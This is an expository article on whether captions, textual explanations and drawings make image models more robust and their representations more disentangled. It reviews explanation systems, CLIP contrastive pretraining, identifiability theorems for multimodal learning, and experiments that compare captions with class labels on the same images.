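# Explaining images with words and words with images: does a second modality make models more robust and their representations more disentangled?

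## What it means for words to explain images, or images to explain words

In machine learning, a modality is a kind of input or output, such as text or images. A multimodal explanation uses one modality to explain a decision about another. A textual explanation states in words why a model reached a decision about an image. A visual explanation is an image, or a marked region of one, that supports or explains a decision.

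The system described in *Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) identifies birds in photographs and gives reasons in words. For example, it explains that a bird is a western grebe because it has "a long white neck, pointy yellow beak, and a red eye". Images can also help with problems posed in words. In *Whiteboard-of-Thought* (2024), Menon, Zemel and Vondrick asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts both text and images, which lowercase letter consists of a circle and a vertical line that touches it on the right and runs downward. When the model reasoned in text alone, its answer was "b". When they had it write code to draw the shape, ran the code and gave it the resulting picture, its answer was "q", which is correct.

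Hendricks and colleagues meant their explanations for users, who are more likely to trust a system that can justify its output. Researchers have also claimed two benefits for the model itself. One is robustness, meaning that the model stays accurate when inputs differ from the training data. The other is a disentangled representation, an internal code in which different parts represent different factors of the world, such as colour and shape.

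### Early systems

Early explanation programs, such as those in medicine and tutoring, mostly filled in fixed sentence templates. Hendricks and colleagues instead trained a neural network to write the sentences. They used 11,788 photographs of 200 North American bird species, with five human-written sentences per photograph. An image classifier supplied visual features and a predicted species, which a second network used to generate the sentence word by word.

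The generator was trained to write sentences that matched the human annotators' words, which kept them true to the photograph, and that identified the species. For the second goal, a separate classifier predicted the species from the generated sentence alone, and the generator's reward was the probability the classifier gave to the right species. "White bird with grey wings" gets a low reward because it fits many species, while a red eye distinguishes the grebe from an albatross. Two experienced bird watchers ranked the output of five versions of the system on 91 images. The full version had the best mean rank, 2.78 (1 is best), a fairly modest improvement on the 3.11 for plain descriptions.

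Hendricks and colleagues distinguished *introspection*, which explains how a model reached its output, from *justification*, which explains how the visible evidence fits the output, and they aimed only at justification. Their annotators had written descriptions rather than reasons. The species label could also make the generated sentence describe the photograph less accurately. Given a picture of a cliff swallow and the label "painted bunting", the generator mentioned colours that were not in the picture.

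In *Multimodal Explanations*, Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) collected human explanations, which the bird system had lacked. Their VQA-X dataset has 41,817 explanations for 32,886 question-answer pairs from visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about an image. Their ACT-X dataset, for activity recognition, has 54,090 explanations for 18,030 images of 397 activities. For ACT-X, annotators completed the sentence "I can tell the person is doing (action) because", without naming the activity again. Other annotators outlined the image regions that best justified the answer, and Park and colleagues used these outlines only for testing.

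Their model combines an answering model with an explanation model, which takes in the image, the question and the answering model's answer, and writes a reason. Each has its own attention map, a 14-by-14 grid of weights over the image that determines how much each region contributes to the output. The explanation model developed its map only through learning to write the human reasons, without being trained on where to point. Park and colleagues compared both maps with the human outlines using Earth Mover's Distance, which measures how much weight must move, and how far, to turn one map into the other (lower is better), and rank correlation (higher is better).

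| Attention map | Distance, VQA-X | Distance, ACT-X | Rank correlation, VQA-X | Rank correlation, ACT-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over the image | 3.60 | 3.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Answering model | 2.77 | 4.78 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Explanation model | 2.64 | 2.54 | 0.34 | 0.39 |

Park and colleagues' results support the narrower claim that training on textual explanations improves the pointing that goes with the explanation. They concluded that it improves the localization of evidence in general, but they compared two maps inside one system, which does not show that the answering model attended to better evidence when it chose the answer. *Attentive Explanations* (2016), an earlier version of the paper, showed separate pointing evidence for the answer and for its justification. The explanation model also receives the answer as an input, which may account for part of the gain. The large improvement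 on ACT-X is measured from a map that was further from the human outlines than a uniform map.

Pointing also improved the text. Judges rated 45.1% of the VQA-X explanations at least as good as the human ones, compared with 40.1% when the explanation model had no attention map. On ACT-X, the figures were 38.2% and 21.4%. In another test, people saw an explanation and the correct answer, then guessed whether the system had answered correctly. Their accuracy rose from 57.5% with no explanation to 70.0% with both text and pointing on VQA-X, and from 51.5% to 80.5% on ACT-X.

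### Where the second modality enters

*A Review of Multimodal Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Sun, An and colleagues, 2024) separates systems that use several modalities to predict from systems that use several modalities to explain. For questions of robustness and disentanglement, it is useful to divide these systems further by whether the added modality can affect the decision.

An explanation produced after a decision cannot change that decision. If engineers freeze the answering model and train a separate explanation generator on top of it, the model still gives the same answers and fails in the same cases.

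If the explanation is instead an extra training target, the model learns to give the answer and the reason together, and errors in the reason change weights that the answer also depends on. The finished model may look the same to a user either way. Park and colleagues used both arrangements. For activity recognition, they trained the answering and explaining parts jointly. For question answering, they trained the answering model first, then either froze it or fine-tuned it.

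Text can also be used in pretraining, before there is a decision to explain. Contrastive pretraining trains an image encoder and a text encoder, two networks that each turn an input into a vector, so that matching images and captions get similar vectors. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Learning of Medical Visual Representations from Paired Images and Text*, did this with X-rays and the radiologists' reports on them. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, simplified the method and used it to train a model, CLIP, on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. They found CLIP much more robust than conventionally trained image classifiers of equal accuracy.

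For a batch of *N* pairs, let $v_i$ be the vector of image *i* and $u_i$ the vector of its caption. The image-to-text loss for that pair is

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(\langle v_i, u_i\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle v_i, u_k\rangle/\tau)}$$

Here $\langle v,u\rangle$ is the cosine similarity of two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, and $\tau$ is a positive number that sets how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. The fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right caption among the *N* captions.

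For example, a batch might contain an image of a dog captioned "a dog" and an image of a boat captioned "a boat", with $\tau$ set to 0.5. Before training, the dog image might be equally similar to both captions, so the fraction is one half and the loss is 0.69. If training brings its similarity to 0.8 with "a dog" and 0.2 with "a boat", the fraction rises to 0.77 and the loss falls to 0.26. If the two similarities were swapped, the loss would be 1.46. A second loss of the same form compares each caption with the images, and CLIP's training averages the two losses over batches of 32,768 pairs.

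The formula does not require a reason, so if every dog in the batch stands on grass and every boat floats on water, an encoder can lower the loss by detecting grass.

Finally, the second modality can serve as an input or a reasoning step while the model works on a problem, as in the drawing of the letter "q". The content of the image matters. Menon and colleagues tested GPT-4o on words spelled out in ASCII art, pictures made of typed characters. The model reached 27.2% accuracy when it reasoned step by step in text, 66.4% when it used drawings it had designed itself, and 22.0% when it was given the characters simply rendered as an image.

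In *Figure It Out*, Chen, Meng and Zhou (2025) trained a model to write code that draws diagrams while it solves mathematics problems posed in text. It scored 79.3% on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The same base model scored 69.2% after text-only training on the same problems. But the text-only model had no code interpreter, so this comparison does not separate the benefit of seeing a diagram from the benefit of running code.

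### Robustness, disentanglement and faithfulness

"Robust" covers at least three properties. One is robustness to *distribution shift*, a systematic difference between training and test data, such as training on photographs and testing on sketches. Models with higher accuracy on ordinary test data also tend to do better on shifted data, so *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) introduced *effective robustness*, the accuracy under the shift beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy would predict. If standard models with 75% ordinary accuracy typically get 45% on sketches, a model with the same ordinary accuracy that gets 55% has an effective robustness of 10 points. According to the same paper, a useful intervention should also raise accuracy under the shift, because a method can score well on effective robustness just by lowering ordinary accuracy.

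A model may also be robust to *shortcuts*, features that predict the label in training but not in general. If most waterbirds in the training photographs appear over water, a classifier can do well in training by recognizing water, but it will then fail on a duck in a field. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues argued in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) that many failures of deep learning are symptoms of this one problem.

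The remaining kind concerns *adversarial perturbations*, small changes to an input chosen to make the model fail. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that such changes can make a model give wrong answers with high confidence. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) recounts the best-known case, in which a change invisible to people made a model classify an image of a panda as a "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

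The field has no agreed definition of disentanglement, as Almudévar and Ortega (2024) note in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*. One common definition requires each coordinate of the representation to change with only one factor, such as shape or colour, while another requires each factor to change only one coordinate. Both assume that factors vary independently, which they rarely do. Bananas are usually yellow, so even a coordinate that encodes only shape carries some information about colour. Almudévar and Ortega therefore propose that each part of the representation should contain everything about its own factor and, once that factor is known, nothing more about the image.

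Work on models like CLIP often uses a form of disentanglement called *linear factorization*, in which the embedding (the vector that represents an input) is a sum of one vector per concept. The embedding of a red circle is the vector for "red" plus the vector for "circle". Changing red to blue therefore changes the embedding by the same vector for circles as for squares. This is relevant to *compositional generalization*, the ability to recognize familiar concepts in combinations never seen in training, such as a blue square after training on red squares, red circles and blue circles. An unseen combination is a special case of distribution shift.

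An explanation can be good because it is *faithful*, meaning that it reports the evidence the model used, or because it is *plausible*, meaning that it convinces people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, point out that a text generator trained on human explanations, as Park's explanation model was, learns to be plausible but isn't guaranteed to be faithful. The bird system learned from descriptions of birds instead, but it too was designed only to justify the label, not to report how the classifier had reached it. To illustrate the danger, Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending together with a convincing reason that played no part in it. They also don't accept better performance by users as evidence of faithfulness, since an explanation can help people spot errors merely by looking worse whenever the model is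 wrong. This objection applies to Park's guessing test.

Faithfulness is still difficult to measure. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), existing tests rest on different assumptions and can disagree across tasks and models. In *Decoding the Multimodal Maze*, Kibria, Lafond and Arslan (2025) reviewed 55 publications, most of them on language or vision-language models, and found that the evaluation of explanations was largely unsystematic.

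### Two claims that can come apart

Both claims are about two models that differ only in that one has a second modality. The robustness claim is that this model keeps more of its accuracy under a specified kind of change (distribution shift, the loss of a shortcut, or adversarial perturbation). The disentanglement claim is that its internal representations separate the factors of variation more cleanly, by a stated measure.

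Saying that words explain images, or that images explain words, is a causal claim. But a model trained with captions has often also seen different images from one trained without them, and extra text may affect training regardless of its meaning. To check for these other causes, a *scrambled control* repeats the same training or prompting with the explanation replaced by irrelevant, shuffled or random content. If the benefit remains, the meaning of the words did not cause it.

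Robustness and disentanglement have long been linked. *Representation Learning* (2012), an influential review, predicted that separating the factors behind the data would make representations much more robust. But it also distinguished disentangling factors from learning invariant features, which are insensitive to some kind of variation. A bird classifier that discards the background will keep working when the background changes from water to land, but may still mix colour and shape in its representation. Conversely, an encoder can store bird and background in separate coordinates, and a classifier trained on top of it can still use the background coordinate because background predicted the label in training.

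The evidence on adversarial attacks is also mixed, and most of it comes from variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short code and rebuild the image from it. *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack* (2019) found no simple relation between a standard disentanglement score and resistance to attack. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space* (2023) attacked the code directly and found that stronger pressure to disentangle made the model easier to attack, although earlier work had found that the same pressure helped against altered input images.

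Disentanglement and robustness can go together under other kinds of change. Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, trained representations whose parts shared no information beyond what the known attributes explained. On images based on handwritten digits and celebrity faces, the models were both disentangled and robust when correlations between attributes changed.

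Findings conflict on how disentanglement relates to compositional generalization. *Vector-based Representation is the Key* (2023) cites two studies of autoencoders in which disentanglement was unrelated or inversely related to it, and *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) still describes the relationship as unclear. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) proves that if a model generalizes compositionally, its embeddings must factorize linearly, with the directions for different concepts at right angles. The proof covers concepts with two values each and a linear classifier trained in the standard way. It also assumes that the classifier is right on every combination and gives the same probabilities whichever permitted training set it learned from.

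Real models only partly meet these conditions. Uselis and colleagues found partial factorization in CLIP, and greater factorization correlated with better accuracy on unseen combinations. They also found partial factorization in DINO, which learns from images without text, so finding it in CLIP is not by itself evidence that language caused it.

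## What theory says a second modality can do

Researchers study these claims mathematically by defining a simple process that generates images and captions from hidden factors, then proving what a model can learn from that data. The simplest version generates only images.

### Why images alone leave factors mixed

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can learn a disentangled representation from unlabelled data unless it makes assumptions about both the data and the model.

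A rotation shows why. Suppose each image shows a ball whose size $z_1$ and colour $z_2$ are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). Now define two other numbers:

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_2-z_1}{\sqrt2}$$

$u_1$ and $u_2$ describe the same points on axes turned by 45 degrees. Like size and colour, they are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution. So there are two equally good accounts of where the images came from, one with size and colour as its factors and one with $u_1$ and $u_2$. Both predict exactly the same images, so more images cannot favour either one. But a representation that stores $u_1$ and $u_2$ is entangled, because changing only the colour changes both coordinates.

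Normal distributions make the example easy because the joint distribution of two independent ones doesn't change when it is rotated. The theorem also covers other independent factors, such as uniformly distributed ones, but the mixing function is then more complicated than a rotation.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six methods meant to produce disentanglement. Random seeds and training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and it seemed impossible to identify the well-disentangled models without labels. The theorem does not rule out disentanglement in practice, since real images may have structure that a suitable model can exploit, and captions can also help.

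### How a caption can break the tie

Suppose each ball comes with a caption that gives its size but not its colour. Two balls of size 1, with colours 0 and 1, have the same caption, so contrastive pretraining pulls their image vectors towards the same point. An encoder that outputs size gives 1 for both. An encoder that outputs the mixture $u_1$ is ruled out because it gives 0.71 for one and 1.41 for the other, and can't match the caption both times.

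If the caption gives both size and colour, the ambiguity returns. CLIP's loss depends only on the similarities between image vectors and text vectors, and rotating all the vectors together leaves those similarities unchanged. Encoders that output $u_1$ and $u_2$ therefore get the same loss as encoders that output size and colour. Training with captions can separate the factors that image and caption share from those they don't, but this loss does not favour putting the shared factors on separate axes.

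### What the theorems recover

Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, proved a general version of this. In their model, an image $x_1$ and a text $x_2$ come from

$$x_1 = f_1(c, s, m_1), \qquad x_2 = f_2(c, \tilde s, m_2)$$

Here $c$ is the content, the factors that are identical in both. The style $s$ may change between image and text, giving $\tilde s$, and $m_1$ and $m_2$ belong to one modality each. With encoders $g_1$ and $g_2$, the analysed loss is

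$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g_1(x_1)-g_2(x_2)\rVert \;-\; \tfrac12\big(H(g_1(x_1))+H(g_2(x_2))\big)$$

The first term is small when paired vectors match. The second favors high entropy $H$, which spreads the vectors out and stops the encoders from giving every input the same vector. If an encoder used style, its vectors would sometimes differ from its partner's, because style sometimes changes within a pair. Ignoring part of the content would lower the entropy.

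According to the theorem, each encoder at the minimum outputs $h(c)$, where $h$ is an invertible function. This output contains all the content and nothing else, but $h$ can mix the content factors in any reversible way. Daunhawer and colleagues call this block-identifiability and point out that it does not meet strict definitions of disentanglement, which require the individual factors to be separated.

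They checked the theorem in simulations by predicting each group of factors from the learned vectors. They measured the predictions with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect prediction and near 0 for useless prediction. With independent factors, $R^2$ was 1.00 for content and 0.00 for everything else. When content influenced style, style could also be predicted, with an $R^2$ of 0.87.

In a harder test with rendered scenes and generated descriptions, the encoders captured the shared factors (an object's shape and position) well once the vectors had about four coordinates. They mostly discarded the object's rotation and the background colour, which the text never described. Contrary to the theorem, they also kept some information about the text's phrasing. Daunhawer and colleagues attribute this to phrasing being discrete, whereas the theorem assumes continuous factors.

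Real captions also omit some details and get others wrong. *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large black cat whose caption omits its size and calls it red. The paper proves that the best encoders depend only on the factors that captions include and never alter, which in this example leaves only shape. An omitted factor does not directly affect the encoder's output vector, but it may still be predictable if it correlates with one that the captions include.

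In one simulation with ten factors, the captions omitted two factors and randomly altered two others. When the factors were independent, the encoder's vectors predicted the six intact ones with an $R^2$ of at least 0.96 and the other four with at most 0.01. When the factors were correlated, the $R^2$ for those four was between 0.57 and 0.68. A probe (a small model that predicts a factor from the vectors) can therefore detect an image's background even if the encoder doesn't use it directly.

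Cai and colleagues also found a gap in this type of proof. Earlier work, including a previous version of their own paper, concluded that $h$ is invertible everywhere. They gave a counterexample with two factors between 0 and 1, in which the encoders reach the minimum loss but give the same vector to (0.3, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.7). Their revised theorem guarantees only local recovery, meaning that slightly different states almost always get different vectors, but very different states may get the same one. The counterexample also seems to apply to Daunhawer and colleagues' theorem, since the proofs share a strategy.

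Several captions of one image can divide the shared block into smaller parts. In *SmartCLIP*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) describe a picture of a teddy bear with two captions, one that mentions the bear and a pen and another that mentions the bear and a chair. Their method learns a mask for each caption that selects which coordinates to compare with the image, and it favours masks that select few. They proved that it can recover the set of concepts in each caption and any union or intersection of these sets. The two captions share only the bear, so the method can isolate it even if no caption mentions it alone. But if every caption that mentions the pen also mentions the paw holding it, the pen and paw stay mixed.

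SmartCLIP raised the accuracy of image retrieval with short captions from 56.1% to 66.0%. This is a practical gain, but retrieval accuracy doesn't measure whether each part of the vector matches one concept.

Work from 2026 extends these guarantees to more than two modalities, but still only for blocks of factors. In *Multimodal LLMs under Pairwise Modalities* (2026), each paired modality needs to reveal only part of the shared block, as long as the modalities together cover all of it. *Aligned, yet distinct* (2026) also aims to isolate the shared information, not the individual factors.

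### A recipe for separate components

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond DAGs*, recover more than blocks of factors, but they need stronger assumptions. They note that some texts describe existing images, while some images are generated from existing texts, so no single causal direction fits all the data. Their latent partial causal model therefore connects the image factors $z_x$ and the text factors $z_t$ without specifying a direction.

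In the first version of the model, $z_x$ is spread evenly over a sphere, and

$$p(z_t \mid z_x) \propto e^{k\, z_t^\top z_x}$$

The text factors are usually close to the image factors but can be anywhere on the sphere. Under these assumptions, the learned image vector is $A z_x$ plus a constant, where $A$ is a rotation or reflection. The vectors preserve the distances between images, but the axes remain unknown.

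The second version places the factors in a convex region, such as a box, and changes the distance in the loss to match. Each learned coordinate then corresponds to a single factor, up to order and scale.

To get separate components from CLIP, Liu and colleagues also assume that the factors are mutually independent. They apply FastICA, which searches for directions along which the data are as independent as possible. For the box version, they first apply principal component analysis (PCA), which lines the data up with the directions of greatest variation.

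If embeddings were spread evenly over a sphere, as the theorem assumes, FastICA could not find the right axes, because an even spread looks the same after any rotation. The method can work only if real embeddings depart from this assumption. The box version avoids this problem, but CLIP's vectors lie on a sphere, so Liu and colleagues have to assume that small regions of the sphere behave like parts of a box.

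They tested the recipe by training a linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors with two labelled images per class from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. These are the results for the largest encoder in the comparison:

| Features | Accuracy on ImageNet (%) | Mean accuracy on four shifted versions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP vectors | 44.97 | 32.51 |
| With FastICA | 45.52 | 34.43 |
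| With PCA and FastICA | 46.57 | 37.13 |

The gains are larger under distribution shift, as one would expect if the features were disentangled. But FastICA normally also rescales the data so that every direction has equal variance, which can help a classifier trained on few examples even if those directions don't match any real factors.

The assumption that text factors can take any value also matters. Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Loss Is Not Enough* that if training pairs always hold some factors fixed, an encoder that distorts distances can reach a lower loss than any encoder that preserves them. Captions hold many factors fixed, since a photograph of a dog rarely has a caption about a cat. Daunhawer and colleagues' theorem requires content to match exactly within a pair, whereas Liu and colleagues' theorem requires every factor to be able to vary, so the two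 theorems can't both apply to the same factor.

### Two mechanisms for robustness

Cai and colleagues' theorem suggests that captions can make a model more robust by leaving things out. If captions never mention the background, the best encoder leaves it out too, so a change of background does no harm. In their simulations, well-chosen omissions improved classification when two of the ten factors shifted, but worsened predictions on unshifted data for tasks that needed the omitted factors.

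Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) offer a different explanation in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*. In their account, the model can be robust even though it still uses the background. They compare contrastive training with ordinary supervised training on labels.

Suppose the task is to tell cows from camels. The animal feature is centred on +1 for cows and −1 for camels, with variance $\sigma^2$ because individual animals look different. The background feature stays close to +1 for grass and −1 for sand. In training, a fraction $p$ of the cows stand on grass and the same fraction of the camels stand on sand. In the test, animal and background are unrelated.

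For linear encoders and a simplified contrastive loss, Xue and colleagues showed that the similarity of an image and a text is approximately a weighted sum of products of their features. Each weight measures how strongly an image feature and a text feature go together in training. For the prompt "cow", this gives

$$\text{score} \approx (1+\sigma^2)\, z_{\text{animal}} + (2p-1)\, z_{\text{background}}$$

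With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $p = 0.95$, the weights are 2 and 0.9. A typical cow on sand scores 2 − 0.9 = 1.1, which is positive, so the model correctly classifies it as a cow.

A supervised model tends to rely on the grass, which looks much the same in every picture and so seems the more dependable clue. As $p$ approaches 1, the supervised model gets at most a third of the mismatched pictures (cows on sand and camels on grass) right, while the contrastive model gets about 69% right. Over all test pictures, the supervised model gets at most 67% right and the contrastive model at least 81%, and no model can exceed 85%.

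Xue and colleagues call the mechanism *intra-class contrasting*. The contrastive loss pushes the picture of one cow away from the captions of other cows. The encoder can't use grass to distinguish two cows that are both standing on it, so it has to learn how cows differ.

This works only if the captions describe the individual cow. If they give just the word "cow", the weight on the animal falls from 2 to 1. The cow on sand then scores only 0.1, and accuracy on mismatched pictures falls to about 50% as $p$ approaches 1. Describing the particular shade of grass makes no difference.

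The other mechanism is *inter-class feature sharing*. Suppose every picture labelled "cow" shows grass, but some pictures labelled "beach" have a cow in the distance, and their captions mention the cow. A supervised model learns little about cows from those beach pictures, but a contrastive model can learn from their captions that cows and grass are separate things.

With 200 classes, a grass signal twice as strong as the cow signal, and incidental features a third as strong as in their own class, Xue and colleagues' formula gives the cow a weight of 0.12 and the grass a weight of 0.02. A cow on sand scores 0.12 − 2 × 0.02 = 0.08, which is higher than the score of any other class. If cows never appeared in other classes, the weights would be 0.01 and 0.02, and the score would be −0.03.

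The captions must also mention these incidental features often enough. In this example, the theorem gives 100% accuracy if captions mention each one more than about 64% of the time, and at most 50% if they mention it less often. A stronger shortcut makes the requirements harder to meet. If the grass signal is ten times as strong as the cow signal, perfect accuracy requires more than 3,500 classes, even with complete captions.

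The two explanations give different results for captions that never mention the background. In Cai and colleagues' analysis, the encoder ignores the background completely. In Xue and colleagues' formula, the background keeps its weight of 0.9, because grass in the image still correlates with "cow" in the caption. The results differ because the two analyses idealize training in different ways, and neither describes real training exactly. Cai and colleagues assume flexible encoders that match every pair exactly, so any use of the background would cause occasional mismatches. Xue and colleagues use a linear loss, which rewards any feature that matches on average.

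Xue and colleagues used images of handwritten digits to test how captions affect robustness. Models had to separate 0–4 from 5–9, and background colour predicted the answer in 99.5% of the training images but not in the test images. Models trained contrastively with simulated captions were more robust than supervised models when the captions identified the particular digit, but they lost much of that robustness when the captions gave only the group. Describing the shade of the background had minimal effect, as the theory predicts.

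They then used two datasets of captioned photographs, MSCOCO and Conceptual Captions, and tested on six shifted versions of ImageNet. To save computation, they trained small networks on top of frozen encoders. Contrastive training gave higher effective robustness than supervised training but lower ordinary accuracy, so the two had similar accuracy on the shifted versions. Replacing the captions with bare labels reduced robustness. When they instead trained encoders from scratch, removing comparisons within a class from the loss also reduced robustness.

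All of these results are for zero-shot classification, in which the model compares an image with a text prompt for each class. Training a new classifier on the image vectors uses labels again, which brings back the preference for grass.

### Assumptions that real captions violate

Real captions are far from complete. In LAION-400M, a dataset of 400 million image-text pairs from the web, Cai and colleagues found that the average colour term appears in 2.16% of captions, and the average term for photo editing in 0.0118%. These figures don't measure how often captions omit a visible colour, since any given colour is absent from most images. Models trained on LAION-400M recognized kinds of concept that captions mention often, such as animals, better than kinds they rarely mention, such as emotions, but emotions may also be harder to see.

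Captions of the same image also differ. *Text as Partial Constraint* (2026) tested frozen CLIP-style models on images with several valid captions. The more an image's captions differed, the more its rank in the search results depended on which caption was used as the query. Daunhawer and colleagues' theorem, however, assumes that the same content appears in every pair.

What people choose to mention depends on the image. Someone might mention a banana's colour only when it isn't yellow, for example. But Xie and colleagues' proof requires that every kind of image content can occur with every choice of what to mention. They suggest that more varied captions could help meet this condition.

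Finally, captions correlate with backgrounds. If captions often read "a cow in a field", the field is part of the shared content, and the theorems predict that the encoder will keep the field as a shortcut. If cows appear only in fields, the data also violate the assumption that every combination of factors can occur.

### What such proofs can and cannot show

A proof can show that a mechanism is possible and what it depends on. It can also show that some fixes won't work. In Cai and colleagues' analysis, for example, more data of the same kind doesn't recover a factor that the captions omit.

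But the theorems on recovering factors apply to encoders that minimise the loss on unlimited data. Real training uses limited data and may stop short of the minimum. Cai and colleagues also note that the loss they analyse is a substitute for the one used in practice and may have a different minimum. Xue and colleagues do analyse training on limited data, but only for linear encoders. So none of these proofs can show that CLIP has separated any particular factors, or that its robustness comes from captions.

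The proofs also don't establish that disentanglement causes robustness. In Xue and colleagues' examples, the contrastive model is robust because it gives the animal enough weight, even if its representation mixes animal and background. Uselis and colleagues' theorem shows that successful generalization implies a factorized representation, not the converse. None of the theorems covers adversarial perturbations.

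## Training image models with and without captions

The dispute over captions began when CLIP lost far less accuracy under distribution shift than earlier image classifiers. ImageNetV2 is a second test set for ImageNet, made by repeating the original collection procedure. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that most ImageNet classifiers lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on it, while CLIP loses 6. OpenAI's announcement of the model, *CLIP*, reports that it closed up to 75% of the gap between benchmark accuracy and accuracy on shifted data. CLIP also matched the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images ResNet-50 was trained on.

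OpenAI suggested that ImageNet classifiers do badly on other datasets because they are optimized for ImageNet. To test this, its researchers used ImageNet's labels to fit a linear classifier to CLIP's image features. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by almost 10 points, but average accuracy on seven shifted datasets did not improve. This explanation does not depend on language. Radford and colleagues at OpenAI also cautioned that CLIP's large and varied set of training images might explain its robustness just as well as its captions could.

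### Measuring effective robustness

Effective robustness compares a model with a baseline curve $\beta$, fitted to standard ImageNet classifiers, which predicts accuracy on the shifted data from accuracy on ImageNet. For a new model $f$,

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big)$$

Standard classifiers with 75% accuracy on ImageNet lose 12 points on ImageNetV2, so $\beta(75\%)$ is 63%. A model with the same ImageNet accuracy that loses only 6 points would score 69%, so its effective robustness would be 69 − 63 = 6 points. A standard classifier that scores 69% on ImageNetV2 has an effective robustness of zero, because its ImageNet accuracy is higher and $\beta$ at that accuracy is also 69%.

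The usual tests use natural distribution shifts, which involve real images instead of digitally corrupted ones. Besides ImageNetV2, they include ImageNet-Sketch (black-and-white sketches), ImageNet-R (paintings and other renditions), ObjectNet (objects photographed against unusual backgrounds and from unusual angles) and ImageNet-A (photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified). CLIP's advantage seems to be largely limited to such shifts. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that on its other tests, CLIP was generally no more robust than standard models.

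### Why released models cannot settle the question

In *Does language help generalization in vision models?*, Devillers, Choksi and colleagues (2021) compared released models that all had a ResNet-50 as their image encoder. Four had learned from images or video together with text: CLIP, TSM, VirTex and ICMLM. The others had learned from images alone, most of them from labelled photographs. On six image datasets, they tested how well each model's features worked for learning from one, five or ten examples per class, clustering images without labels, and training a linear classifier. The models trained with text did no better than the others, and often did worse. CLIP and VirTex were also less robust than ordinary image classifiers to adversarial attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images.

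However, these models were trained on very different data. CLIP was trained on 400 million images, about 300 times as many as the standard ResNet-50, while VirTex and ICMLM were trained on only about 120,000, less than a tenth as many as the ResNet-50. The best model overall, BiT-M, was trained on 14 million labelled images, and its labels included the bird species in one of the six test datasets. Differences in data could therefore have hidden a benefit of language here, and could also have created the apparent benefit in the original comparison of CLIP with ImageNet classifiers.

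The two comparisons also measured different things. Devillers and colleagues mostly tested how useful a model's features are for a new task, whereas effective robustness concerns the same task on images from a different distribution. Fang and colleagues pointed out that Devillers and colleagues also did not adjust for ordinary accuracy.

### The same images with labels or captions

To separate the effect of language from the effect of the data, Fang and colleagues needed images with both class labels and their original text. Many ImageNet photographs came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so they traced 463,622 of them back to their Flickr pages and recovered the titles, descriptions and tags. In the resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, the text includes the name of the correct class for 94% of images, but it often describes the image poorly. For example, a photograph of a payphone is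 titled "A Phone Call at Night".

They then trained a CLIP model on the images and captions, and an ordinary classifier with the same image encoder on the images and labels. When they plotted accuracy on shifted test sets against ImageNet accuracy, both kinds of model fell on roughly the same line, so captions added no effective robustness. Neither model came close to the effective robustness of the released CLIP.

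Half a million captions may be too few for a model to learn what words mean, so Fang and colleagues repeated the training with the text encoder from the released CLIP, which had learned from 400 million captions. They froze this encoder in one version and kept training it in another. Accuracy improved in both, but effective robustness didn't.

The Flickr text reduced ordinary accuracy. A CLIP model trained on it reached 31.5% on ImageNet, while one trained on the same images with captions of the form "a photo of a" plus the class name reached 50.5%. The ordinary classifier reached 48.7%.

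A second experiment used YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr images that does make CLIP robust. Fang and colleagues first trained an encoder on the images alone with SimCLR, a contrastive method that matches two altered copies of the same image. They then searched the captions for the names of ImageNet classes, kept the 11% of images whose caption named exactly one, and used those names as labels to train a classifier. This model had no text encoder, but it reached 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted datasets. CLIP trained on the same images and all their captions reached 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two models had similar effective robustness.

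Fang and colleagues also tested more than a hundred variations of the text prompts that CLIP uses to classify images. Some prompts increased effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate. Random guessing has the same effect. If a standard classifier with 75% accuracy on ImageNet and 63% on ImageNetV2 guesses on half of the images, its scores fall to about 37.5% and 31.5%. If standard models with 37.5% on ImageNet usually get 28% on ImageNetV2, the guessing model has an effective robustness of 3.5 points, although it is less accurate on both tests than it was before guessing.

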